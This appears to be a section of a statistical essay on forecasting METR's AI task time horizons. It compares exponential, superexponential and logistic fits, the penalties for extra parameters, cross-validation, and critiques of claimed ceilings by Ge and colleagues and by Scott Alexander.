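All of these intervals assume that growth is exponential. Every round of METR's bootstrap fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the resulting interval shows which exponentials are compatible with the data but doesn't account for the possibility that growth is superexponential or logistic.

If growth is speeding up, more data can make the interval more misleading, because it narrows around an average pace that is already out of date. In the earlier example of eleven points with an average doubling time of 131 days, the 95% range was about 113 to 155 days. If each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would be doubling every 94 days by the end of the record, well below that range.

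Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters, and they worried that more flexible curves would overfit their 12 frontier models. This is a sensible way to summarise the data, but other curves remain possible. A forecaster who wants the error bars to include that uncertainty has to fit other curves too and give each a probability.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

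Even if average growth is exponential, the error bars depend on whether an unusually good model makes later models better too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two ways of adding errors to an exponential trend. Let y_t be the logarithm of the quantity at step t, and μ its average growth per step. If errors are independent around a line,

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t.

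In a random walk with drift,

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

If the errors are independent, knowing that one model is far above the line doesn't help a forecaster predict whether the next one will be too. In a random walk, each model starts from the previous model's level, so the shock n_t persists and later shocks add to it.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m past steps and predicts τ steps ahead. For a random walk with shocks of typical size K, the average squared error of the forecast is

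K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which make the error grow even if the forecaster knows μ exactly. The second comes from the error in estimating μ. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ by dividing the change from the first point to the last by m, so the points in between affect only the estimate of K.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. They repeatedly took six years of data, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Allowing each year's shock to carry over partly into the next removed most of the difference. Even after 33 years in which solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, their method gave a 5% chance that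 the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

Treated as a random walk, METR's revised horizons for the two GPT-4 versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have shocks of about 0.95 per year in the natural logarithm, which gives a rough idea of K for AI. The table compares the resulting forecasts with those from eleven points with independent errors of 0.4. Both records cover 2.7 years. Each entry is the factor above or below the forecast within which the horizon should fall with 95% probability.

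| Years ahead | Independent errors around a line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 33 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 110 |

At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 9 in either direction is about 14 months of growth. The random walk also makes the past doubling time much less certain. The six horizons give 151 days, with a 95% range of roughly 90 to 470, compared with METR's 107 to 161.

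The right-hand column probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because it treats every measurement error as a lasting change in AI progress. But the calculation also ignores the uncertainty in K, which five steps are too few to estimate well. Shocks of this size would not be unusual for such fast growth, since technologies that improved faster in Farmer and Lafond's data also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, by 0.84 a year in the natural logarithm, with shocks of 0.83, and METR's horizons have grown about twice as fast as that.

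METR's series probably contains both kinds of error. A model may do well because a few tasks happen to suit it, and that luck may not carry over to later models. But when developers find a better training method, they usually keep using it, so the gain lasts. Testing the same models on new tasks would help separate the two, because the effect of luck with particular tasks would mostly disappear while real gains would remain.

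## Fitting rival curves and comparing them

The error bars in the previous section hold only if growth is exponential. To relax that assumption, a forecaster fits several curves to the same points, compares how well they fit, and accounts for how a flexible curve can fit noise. With only a dozen points, a careless choice at any of these steps can reverse the result.

### Fitting every curve on the same scale

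The usual method, least squares, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. For time horizons, the errors should be differences between logarithms:

RSS = Σ(ln hᵢ − ln ĥᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the measured horizon of model i, ĥᵢ is the curve's value on that model's release date, and RSS is the residual sum of squares. With this measure, a twofold error counts the same at 3 minutes as at 12 hours. In raw minutes, a twofold overestimate is an error of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. After squaring, the Opus 4.6 error counts about 42,000 times as much, so the early models have almost no effect on a fit to raw minutes.

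The two scales are easy to mix up. In 2025, a forum post reported that a hyperbolic curve fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential. The writer had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared their squared errors on the raw scale. One version of the hyperbola had about a sixth of the exponential's error. When another user refitted the exponential to the raw horizons, its error fell to half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The first writer agreed and added a correction.

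Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also compare errors in raw minutes when they argue for a logistic curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, though they acknowledge that their fits minimise different measures of error.

### What an extra parameter costs

A parabola always fits the logarithms at least as well as a straight line, so two standard scores add a penalty for each parameter. For least-squares fits with normally distributed errors, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are, up to a constant,

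AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of points and k the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the errors. The curve with the lower score wins. AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new data of the same kind, while BIC approximates how probable each curve is if all were equally probable at the start. AIC is too lenient in small samples, so statisticians often add a correction:

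AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

An exponential has three fitted parameters (a starting level, a growth rate and the error size), and a parabola fitted to the logarithm has four. With eleven points, the parabola's extra penalty is 2 under AIC, 2.4 under BIC and 5.2 under AICc.

The table shows the effect of these penalties in the earlier example, which has eleven evenly spaced points over 2.7 years, independent errors of 0.4 in the natural logarithm, and an average doubling time of 131 days. It gives the approximate chance that a forecaster will choose the parabola, first when growth is truly exponential and then when each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (d = 0.9).

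| Rule | Reduction in RSS needed to choose the parabola | Chance of choosing it if d = 1 | Chance of choosing it if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 17% | 24% | 60% |
| BIC | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| AICc | 38% | 6% | 29% |
| Significance test at 5% | 40% | 5% | 26% |

The strict rules rarely raise a false alarm, but they miss real curvature about three times in four. With AICc, a forecaster selects the exponential 94% of the time when it is true and 71% of the time when d = 0.9. Selecting it is therefore only 1.3 times as likely when it is true, so a forecaster who began with equal odds on the two possibilities should move only to 57% for the exponential. For the bend to be detected 80% of the time, d would have to be roughly 0.8, with each doubling taking a fifth less time than the last. Finding "no significant curvature" in a series of this size is weak evidence that there is none. The same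 applies to growth that is slowing at a similar rate.

The penalties are useful because a forecaster who always chose the parabola would often extrapolate noise. But they test whether the data justify an extra parameter, which is a different question from whether growth is curved.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses AICc to compare an exponential with a three-parameter hyperbola. It converts the scores to Akaike weights, which are proportional to e^(−AICc/2) and add up to 1. For METR's 50% horizons, the exponential gets 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. If the series had about a dozen points, the penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter would by itself favour the exponential by a factor of 6 to 10, depending on whether the error size is counted as a parameter. In that case, the near tie means that the hyperbola fit the points noticeably better, but not by enough to offset the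 penalty. The post suggests that cross-validation might be a better test.

Kwa and colleagues compare curves less formally in an appendix to METR's original study. They found that a straight line in raw minutes and a hyperbola both fitted the horizons since 2019 poorly, whereas the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96. They also discuss a double exponential and a logistic curve but report no fits for them, because a double exponential can imitate an exponential almost exactly and the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. A good fit by either would therefore reveal little.

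The high R² is weak evidence against curvature, because in the eleven-point example a straight line fitted to error-free points with d = 0.9 would still have an R² of about 0.99. A poor fit by the simplest hyperbola, y = A/(T − t), is also weak evidence against milder curvature. Its doubling time halves with every doubling (d = 0.5), which is far more extreme than the hyperbola with d = 0.87 in the opening table.

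### Testing curves on data left out

Cross-validation scores a curve on data left out of the fit. It needs no explicit penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that fits noise will usually predict the left-out points badly. The test can still mislead if those points are too easy to predict.

In the leave-one-out version, the forecaster removes one result, fits the curve to the rest, records how well it predicts the missing result, and repeats this for every result. For a Bayesian model, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the missing results:

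score = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all the other results)

The difficulty of a held-out test depends on what is left out. Repeated runs by the same model on the same task usually agree, so predicting one run from the others is almost trivial. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by leaving out whole families of related tasks. For growth curves, the natural unit to leave out is a whole AI model. Even then, most omitted models were released between others that remain in the data, so the forecaster only has to fill a gap, which is much easier than predicting beyond the last release.

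Expanding-window cross-validation is closer to real forecasting. The forecaster fits each curve to the earliest AI models, predicts later ones, adds the next model to the fit and repeats. The table shows the results for seven of the models METR measured. The first fit uses the two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Each fit uses least squares on the logarithms of the horizons, which are in minutes.

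| Latest model in the fit | Model to predict | Measured horizon | Exponential | Parabola in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5 | 214 | 150 | 440 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 300 | 870 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 450 | 790 |

The parabola always fit the models already included more closely than the exponential did, but its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.4 for the exponential. Its early predictions were poor because the two GPT-4 versions have almost equal horizons, and with so few later points, the parabola turned that flat start into a very steep finish. Its estimated curvature fell by about two-thirds as new models were added.

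In the last round, the parabola's prediction was much closer than the exponential's, so a forecaster who began testing only then would have preferred the parabola. Three rounds are too few to show which curve predicts better, and the last one is slightly biased against the exponential because the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes METR's correction of its regularization mistake and the earlier figures don't.

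### Four shapes, nearly equal scores

Earlier sections used forecasts from *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss's forum reanalysis from early 2026. Moss fits the growth curve, the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together to the models' successes and failures on the tasks, whereas METR first estimates the horizons and then fits a line to them. Moss's method allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and the uncertainty about those difficulties carries over into the forecast.

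The four trends in ability were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points. Each score is a sum over many results, some of which favour one curve and some another, so a forecaster has to compare the gap with its standard error, even though a difference of 6 in a log-likelihood corresponds to a factor of about 400. Moss treats the four fits as equally good, but their forecasts, given with 95% credible intervals, were far apart.

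| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval shows the uncertainty that remains if its curve is right. For the 125-year horizon, the linear and quadratic intervals overlap by only about nine months, so a forecaster who published just one would leave out most of the dates in the other.

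Moss's estimated date for an infinite horizon stayed close to its prior, the range of dates assumed at the start, because the data were about equally likely under every date. Anyone who publishes a "singularity date" from METR's horizons should also publish the prior, because the date may reflect little more than that assumption.

In a comment on the post, Thomas Kwa objected that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the revised series. He expected the longer record to favour the straight line and a power law close to it, and the other curves to fit the early trend badly. Moss then refitted all four curves to the old and new data together. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank to about 3 points instead of growing.

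However, none of the four smooth curves could follow the kink in the longer record well. Moss considered two straight lines joined around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not fit them because the computations take a long time. The four curves may therefore have scored equally because they all missed the kink. The comparison also can't show whether the joined lines would have fit better, since it ranks only the curves that were included.

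Forecasts for an 80% success rate also depend on how that rate is defined. Moss's linear trend reaches 125 years in December 2032 on average for a task of typical difficulty for its length. The date is August 2034 for a task drawn at random from those of the same length, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss first thought METR's published figures were for typical tasks, but withdrew the claim after commenters replied that METR's method is closer to the average over random tasks. With the random-task definition, the quadratic reaches 125 years in December 2030, almost four years before the linear trend, so the choice of curve moves the date more than the definition does.

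### Eight curves and a six-month test

In April 2026, Epoch AI used expanding windows to test whether AI progress had accelerated on four measures: its Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built. One of these combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other is based on WeirdML V2, in which AI models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score or the logarithm of the horizon, and t is the time since the first observation.

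| Epoch AI's name | Formula for y | What it means for METR's horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, then exponential growth at a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | Exponential growth, perhaps with one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Mildly superexponential growth |
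| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Superexponential growth |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Superexponential growth |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite horizon at date t₀ |

Epoch AI first fitted all the curves to METR's series up to January 2024 and predicted the results of later models. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the process after each. It recorded errors for the next model and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main test in advance, which limited its freedom to pick whichever period gave the clearest result.

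Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Some versions included only record-setting models, one followed the main numbered releases of three large developers, and others used daily values. Epoch AI removed single observations, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and checked whether the ranking changed to see which curves were close to the best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

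Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration, compared with a single line, on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores improved roughly two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several curves that keep bending upwards also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate of growth.

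On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may have helped less there, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML also has few scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. It is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up are not very strong evidence for one, because they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Many of the same AI models also appear in all three.

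The six-month test is also limited because METR's series from January 2024 to early 2026 contains only about four separate six-month periods, although overlapping windows produce many more predictions. The first of these windows ended before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so there were not yet any reasoning models to fit a line to. Epoch AI included the split because it already knew reasoning models had arrived. Cross-validation protects against overfitting a curve's parameters, but it can't correct for choosing the curve with hindsight.

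Most of Epoch AI's curves also could not bend downwards. For example, Epoch AI required the quadratic's c to be zero or positive, and it included no curve with a ceiling. Only the split and piecewise lines could have shown a slower pace at the end. The study is therefore a good test of whether progress sped up, but a poor test of whether it has since begun to level off.

### One break or continuing curvature

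After a break, growth can continue exponentially at a faster but steady rate, while a smooth bend keeps shortening the doubling time. The two can look nearly identical in past data. A line with one kink in the middle reproduces 94% of a parabola's squared departure from a straight line. In the eleven-point example with d = 0.9, the parabola typically differs from the closest straight line by about 15%, but from the closest kinked line by only about 4%. Telling a kink from a smooth curve would take about 850 points over the same 2.7 years, roughly sixteen times as many as detecting the bend at all.

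The next table shows that the two shapes give very different forecasts. All three of its curves are fits to the same 2.7 years of growth with d = 0.9.

| | Straight line | Line with one kink | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the end of the record | 131 days | 109 days | 94 days |
| Growth over the next year | 7-fold | 10-fold | 20-fold |
| Growth over the next two years | 48-fold | 100-fold | 680-fold |

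A common way to look for a break is the Chow test. It compares one line through all the points with separate lines before and after a given date:

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂)/(n − 4)]

RSS₀ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are those for the two separate lines. A large F means that splitting the record reduces the errors more than adding two parameters normally would. The standard threshold is valid only if the forecaster chose the date of the split in advance, so someone who tries every date and keeps the largest F needs a higher threshold.

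*TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, uses such a scan. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months before a break in December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. Re-estimating the break date in each bootstrap sample gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time. Fixing the date narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which understates the uncertainty. Both intervals come from a model with a break, so neither allows for a smooth acceleration.

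A break test can't settle that question. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* shows mathematically that, given enough data, such a test will find a break in a series that accelerates smoothly, and the date it returns need not correspond to any event. Fitting a flexible curve instead can weaken the evidence for acceleration. When the study fitted a quadratic to 672 monthly temperatures from one dataset, the estimated curvature was 5.5 times its standard error. This ratio fell to 2.2 when the study also estimated the shape of the curve from the data.

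The same study describes how quickly a conclusion can change. Using data up to 2023, Beaulieu and colleagues detected no recent surge in warming. Foster and Rahmstorf added data from 2024 and reported acceleration with over 98% confidence. The two analyses also used different methods, but 2023 and 2024 were exceptionally warm. A strong new AI model at the end of a much shorter series could similarly change the conclusion.

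False alarms are also a problem with AI data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method that fits two joined lines and reports an acceleration when the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling of pace within two to three months if all the models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm would therefore multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only about 2.6, even if the method never missed one. On real benchmark scores, the fitted lines met at April 2024 and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just below the threshold of two.

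Moss and Epoch AI can both be right. Epoch AI found that a single line fitted to early data predicted later models less accurately than curves that allow for a speed-up. Moss found that METR's data don't show whether growth is exponential or superexponential. A single switch to a faster exponential would fit both findings, because growth speeds up once but the doubling time doesn't keep shrinking. Continuing curvature would also fit both, since Epoch AI's smooth upward-bending curves did well and Moss's power law bent upwards too. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

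A third possibility is that the gain was temporary. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 may have come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions and rewarding successful results. If developers have already found the easiest improvements of this kind, growth will slow once those improvements are used up. If the new training keeps improving models more efficiently than the old methods did, the faster pace could last. Other things also changed in the same months, including how much computing power models use to answer a question, so the date of the break doesn't identify its cause.

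A forecaster could test for continuing curvature by fitting a curve only to models released since the break. Their horizons should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale after a single step, but keep bending upwards if growth is still accelerating. However, this test discards the earlier part of an already short record. With eight frontier models over two years, errors of 0.4 and a doubling time of 109 days, a d of 0.9 would produce a curvature only about as large as its standard error.

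## Judging a claim that growth is levelling off

Most of the curves Epoch AI compared could only bend upwards, so its study is little help in deciding whether AI progress is nearing a ceiling. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that it is nearing one. Their fit put the inflection point in METR's time horizons eight months earlier.

### A ceiling of three to four hours

Ge and colleagues took 15 frontier models from METR's first task suite, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons:

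h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, written K in earlier sections. The three constants minimise the mean squared error in minutes. The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, and growth since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 forms the nearly straight middle of the S.

They also fitted a two-component model, which multiplies a curve for "base" ability by a curve for reasoning. The table gives the mean squared errors they report, and the square root of each as a typical error.

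| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the first suite, METR (2026) gives 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Linear interpolation between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

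A rough refit to nine of the fifteen models gives much the same answer, with the inflection point about a month later and a ceiling of about four hours. The nine are two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The other six all came out before o1 and had shorter horizons, so they hardly affect a fit to horizons measured in minutes.

### Why the logistic curve scored so well

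METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so it was bound to do badly when scored in raw minutes. Ge and colleagues concede this. They add that they judged every curve on the points used to fit it and that their models have more parameters.

Much of the logistic curve's advantage disappears when both curves are fitted to minimise the same error. For the nine models in the refit, an exponential fitted to values measured in minutes has 2.3 times the squared error of the logistic curve, compared with twelve times in the published table. With only nine points, AICc's penalty for the extra parameter almost exactly offsets the logistic curve's better fit, so the two curves tie.

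Fitting the curve in minutes also makes the result depend mostly on the latest models. If every horizon were off by the same percentage, the last four models, all released within a seven-month span of 2025, would contribute about nine-tenths of the total squared error. The refitted logistic curve gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of about half a minute, a tenth of METR's estimate, but this adds less to the squared error than a 9% miss on Grok 4. On a logarithmic scale, the logistic curve that best fits the same nine estimates has no ceiling, which makes it an exponential.

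The last row of the table is another reason to distrust the scores. The model with two exponentials reduces to a single exponential, the same shape as METR's, if the reasoning component contributes nothing. It should therefore be able to match METR's curve, but its error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to the AI systems' successes and failures on tasks, and only afterwards calculated the errors in minutes. The scores partly reflect this difference in method, so they can't be used to rank the shapes.

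### The model that was left out

The fifteen models don't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the preprint appeared. METR's estimate for it on the first suite was 289 minutes, 40% above the implied ceiling.

Adding this one reading to the nine removes the ceiling even when the errors are measured in minutes. The fit keeps improving as the inflection point moves further into the future, until the curve is an exponential. The reading was very uncertain, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it did not prove that horizons had passed 206 minutes. But the four-hour ceiling was not well supported if one extra point could remove it.

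METR itself avoids logistic fits, partly because it has seen no slowdown and partly because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason also applies to Ge and colleagues' ceiling.

Later models provide a better test, once the ceiling is converted to METR's revised suite. On that suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes. Interpolating between them to 6 June gives 163 minutes, and doubling that gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours.

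| Model | Added to METR's chart | Horizon on the revised suite | Multiple of the converted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | About 6 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | About 16 hours | 3.0 |

The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from Lee, who describes Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as twice as long. METR published the Opus 4.6 figure on the day the preprint went online. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports the figure for Claude Mythos Preview and repeats METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

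The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is not enough on its own to rule out the converted ceiling of 5.4 hours, because its interval starts at 5 hours. In its March note, METR (2026) also found that the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which leaves a much smaller margin above the ceiling. Later models strengthen the case against the ceiling because their estimates are higher still, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly finished tasks of about a working week in September. These estimates would all have to be far too high for the true values to be under 5.4 hours.

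Ge and colleagues end by describing growth as "plateauing or possibly linear", but linear growth doesn't fit the later data either. From o1 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose by about 2.7 minutes a week. At that pace, it would have taken until late 2029 to reach the 12 hours that METR measured three months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. The change of task suite can't explain a gap that large.

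### Multiplying S-curves

The model with two components raises a more interesting possibility, that apparently steady exponential growth consists of separate advances, each with its own ceiling. Ge and colleagues write it as

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)),

where b is base ability and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the sizes of the two contributions. In the version they favour, b and r are both logistic curves. They put the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024, shortly after o1-preview, and that of r at 6 June 2026, exactly a year after that of their single curve. They give no error range for either date. The second was still four months away when they published, and the growth of r until then could hardly determine it.

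They support the model with a theorem about k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

The theorem divides growth into three phases. Before the first inflection point f grows exponentially, after the last it levels off, and in between it follows approximately

ln f(x) ≈ −(α/2)(k − x/α)².

In the middle phase, the proportional growth rate (the slope of ln f) is k − x/α, so it falls linearly from k to zero. Each curve contributes 1 to this rate while it is far below its own inflection point and almost nothing once it is far above. Ge and colleagues describe this phase as continued exponential growth with a decaying base, which makes it sound steadier than it is.

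With three well-spaced curves, the growth rate starts at 3, falls to about 2, then to about 1, and finally to zero. The doubling time triples before the last curve flattens. On a logarithmic chart, this growth bends downwards long before it stops, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024.

In the formula they fitted to METR's data, by contrast, the second factor is 1 + γ₂r, which equals 1 until reasoning arrives, then rises and settles at 1 + γ₂. Suppose a new advance of this kind arrives every 14 months and each raises the horizon tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon then climbs in rounded steps, with an average doubling time of about 130 days while advances keep arriving. If no successor follows, growth stops when the last advance is complete, but until then the data look the same whether or not another advance is coming.

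For this reason, Ge and colleagues say that the answer depends on whether AI will have another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can settle this. Extrapolating METR's line does require assuming that such breakthroughs will continue, but METR's data don't show that past growth came from two separable components. Ge and colleagues list the assumption that these components multiply among those that still need testing.

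Their particular version can also be checked against later readings. From 6 June 2026, both curves would be past their inflection points, so neither factor could more than double and the horizon would stay below four times its level on that date. Their projection follows METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so the early June level can be estimated by extending METR's old doubling time of 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This gives just under 6 hours, and so an upper limit of about 23 hours in the units of the first suite. The model's true ceiling is probably much lower, because the base curve was already 18 months past its own inflection point.

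Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February, four months before this forecast would have reached six. METR's old exponential would have given about 4 hours for that month. Horizons grew faster than either forecast predicted, which counts against both.

### The part that survives

Ge and colleagues say they aim to highlight how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Much of their argument holds up as a warning about those forecasts. METR's data in early 2026 did not rule out a ceiling, as Moss also found in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

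But they also claim that the data do not support exponential growth and that the inflection point has already passed. Those claims depend on the fit in minutes and on the choice of the last model, and later readings have made them very hard to defend. The preprint became a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and its title changed from a question to a statement that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The abstract of *Position* keeps the two-component model and the claim that the inflection point has passed, mentions no newer readings, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

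### Expecting a trend to last as long again

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to assuming it will do so just as someone is analysing it. He argues that anyone who expects a ceiling soon should either explain what will cause it or use a default for trends they don't understand.

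His default is Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last L years in total. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life, the fraction t/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if t/L is no greater than t/(t + s), so

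P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%.

The calculation is correct, but the answer depends on several choices. Astral Codex Ten describes the rule both as an average and as a median. The formula above gives a median of seven more years but an infinite average. To get an average of seven more years, one could use a steeper curve from the same family (the Pareto distributions), in which the trend has a (7/9)² chance of lasting two more years. The chance that it ends within two years is then 40%, and the median remaining life is 2.9 years. Alexander also wonders what it would mean for AI to follow a Pareto distribution.

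The starting date matters at least as much. The last column below uses 5.1 years, which is how long an exponential that doubles every 131 days takes to grow from 12 hours to 125 working years.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Ends within two years | Lasts another 5.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 64% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
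| April 2024, possible change of pace | About 2 years | 50% | 28% |

Alexander's wording seems to favour the last row. He says the median time until an unexplained trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. If progress sped up in 2024, that time is counted from 2024. A change of shape can also be another acceleration, so even a 50% chance of a change would mean a lower chance that growth levels off.

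The rule also assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. Alexander illustrates this with a passer-by who comes across a geyser and reads on a sign when it last erupted. The passer-by arrives more or less at random, but people usually ask whether a trend is ending after something prompts them, such as a disappointing measurement or a very long run of growth. Alexander also points out that forecasters know something about AI, including how companies build data centres and what these cost. He offers the rule for people who distrust forecasts based on such knowledge. It is a reasonable starting point, but better evidence should quickly replace it.

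### Ceilings called too early

Alexander supports his reply with three forecasts that growth or decline would level off. The first is the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues, which he shows on a chart where the next model released is far above the curve. The United Nations also repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

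These examples show that people can predict a ceiling too early, but they don't show how often this happens. Alexander presents them as a "hall of fame" of mistakes, so the list excludes correct predictions. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to collect published predictions of levelling off before knowing which had failed, then count both the successes and the failures.

He does mention one trend that levelled off, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, each with its own limit, and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody found it worthwhile to build a successor. This looks much like the staircase that Ge and colleagues describe for AI. An engineer who extrapolated the trend, expecting another generation of engine, would have been wrong, even though every earlier generation had been followed by another.

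The solar projections come from the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*, though Alexander attributes them to a "World Energy Organization". In the chart he reproduces, each edition projects that yearly additions of solar power will stay near their latest level, and each time they kept growing. The agency presents its projections as scenarios based on stated policies, so they were not quite predictions, but anyone who used them as forecasts would have repeatedly underestimated solar power. Because the same organisation made all of them about the same technology, they should count as one persistent error rather than a dozen independent failures.

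Epidemics are a useful contrast because everyone knows they end. Alexander suggests that a forecaster can predict an epidemic's course from how fast the infection spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are susceptible. In the simplest textbook model, infections peak when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/R, where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. With an R of 2, that happens after half the population has caught the disease, and with an R of 3, after two-thirds.

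In practice, the forecaster has to estimate R from the early cases, and people change their behaviour. If a lockdown brings R below 1, infections peak while almost everyone is still susceptible. Castro and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the Spanish outbreak of 2020 and could not predict the peak while cases were still growing. A forecaster can therefore know that a ceiling exists, and even what causes it, without being able to predict when growth will reach it.

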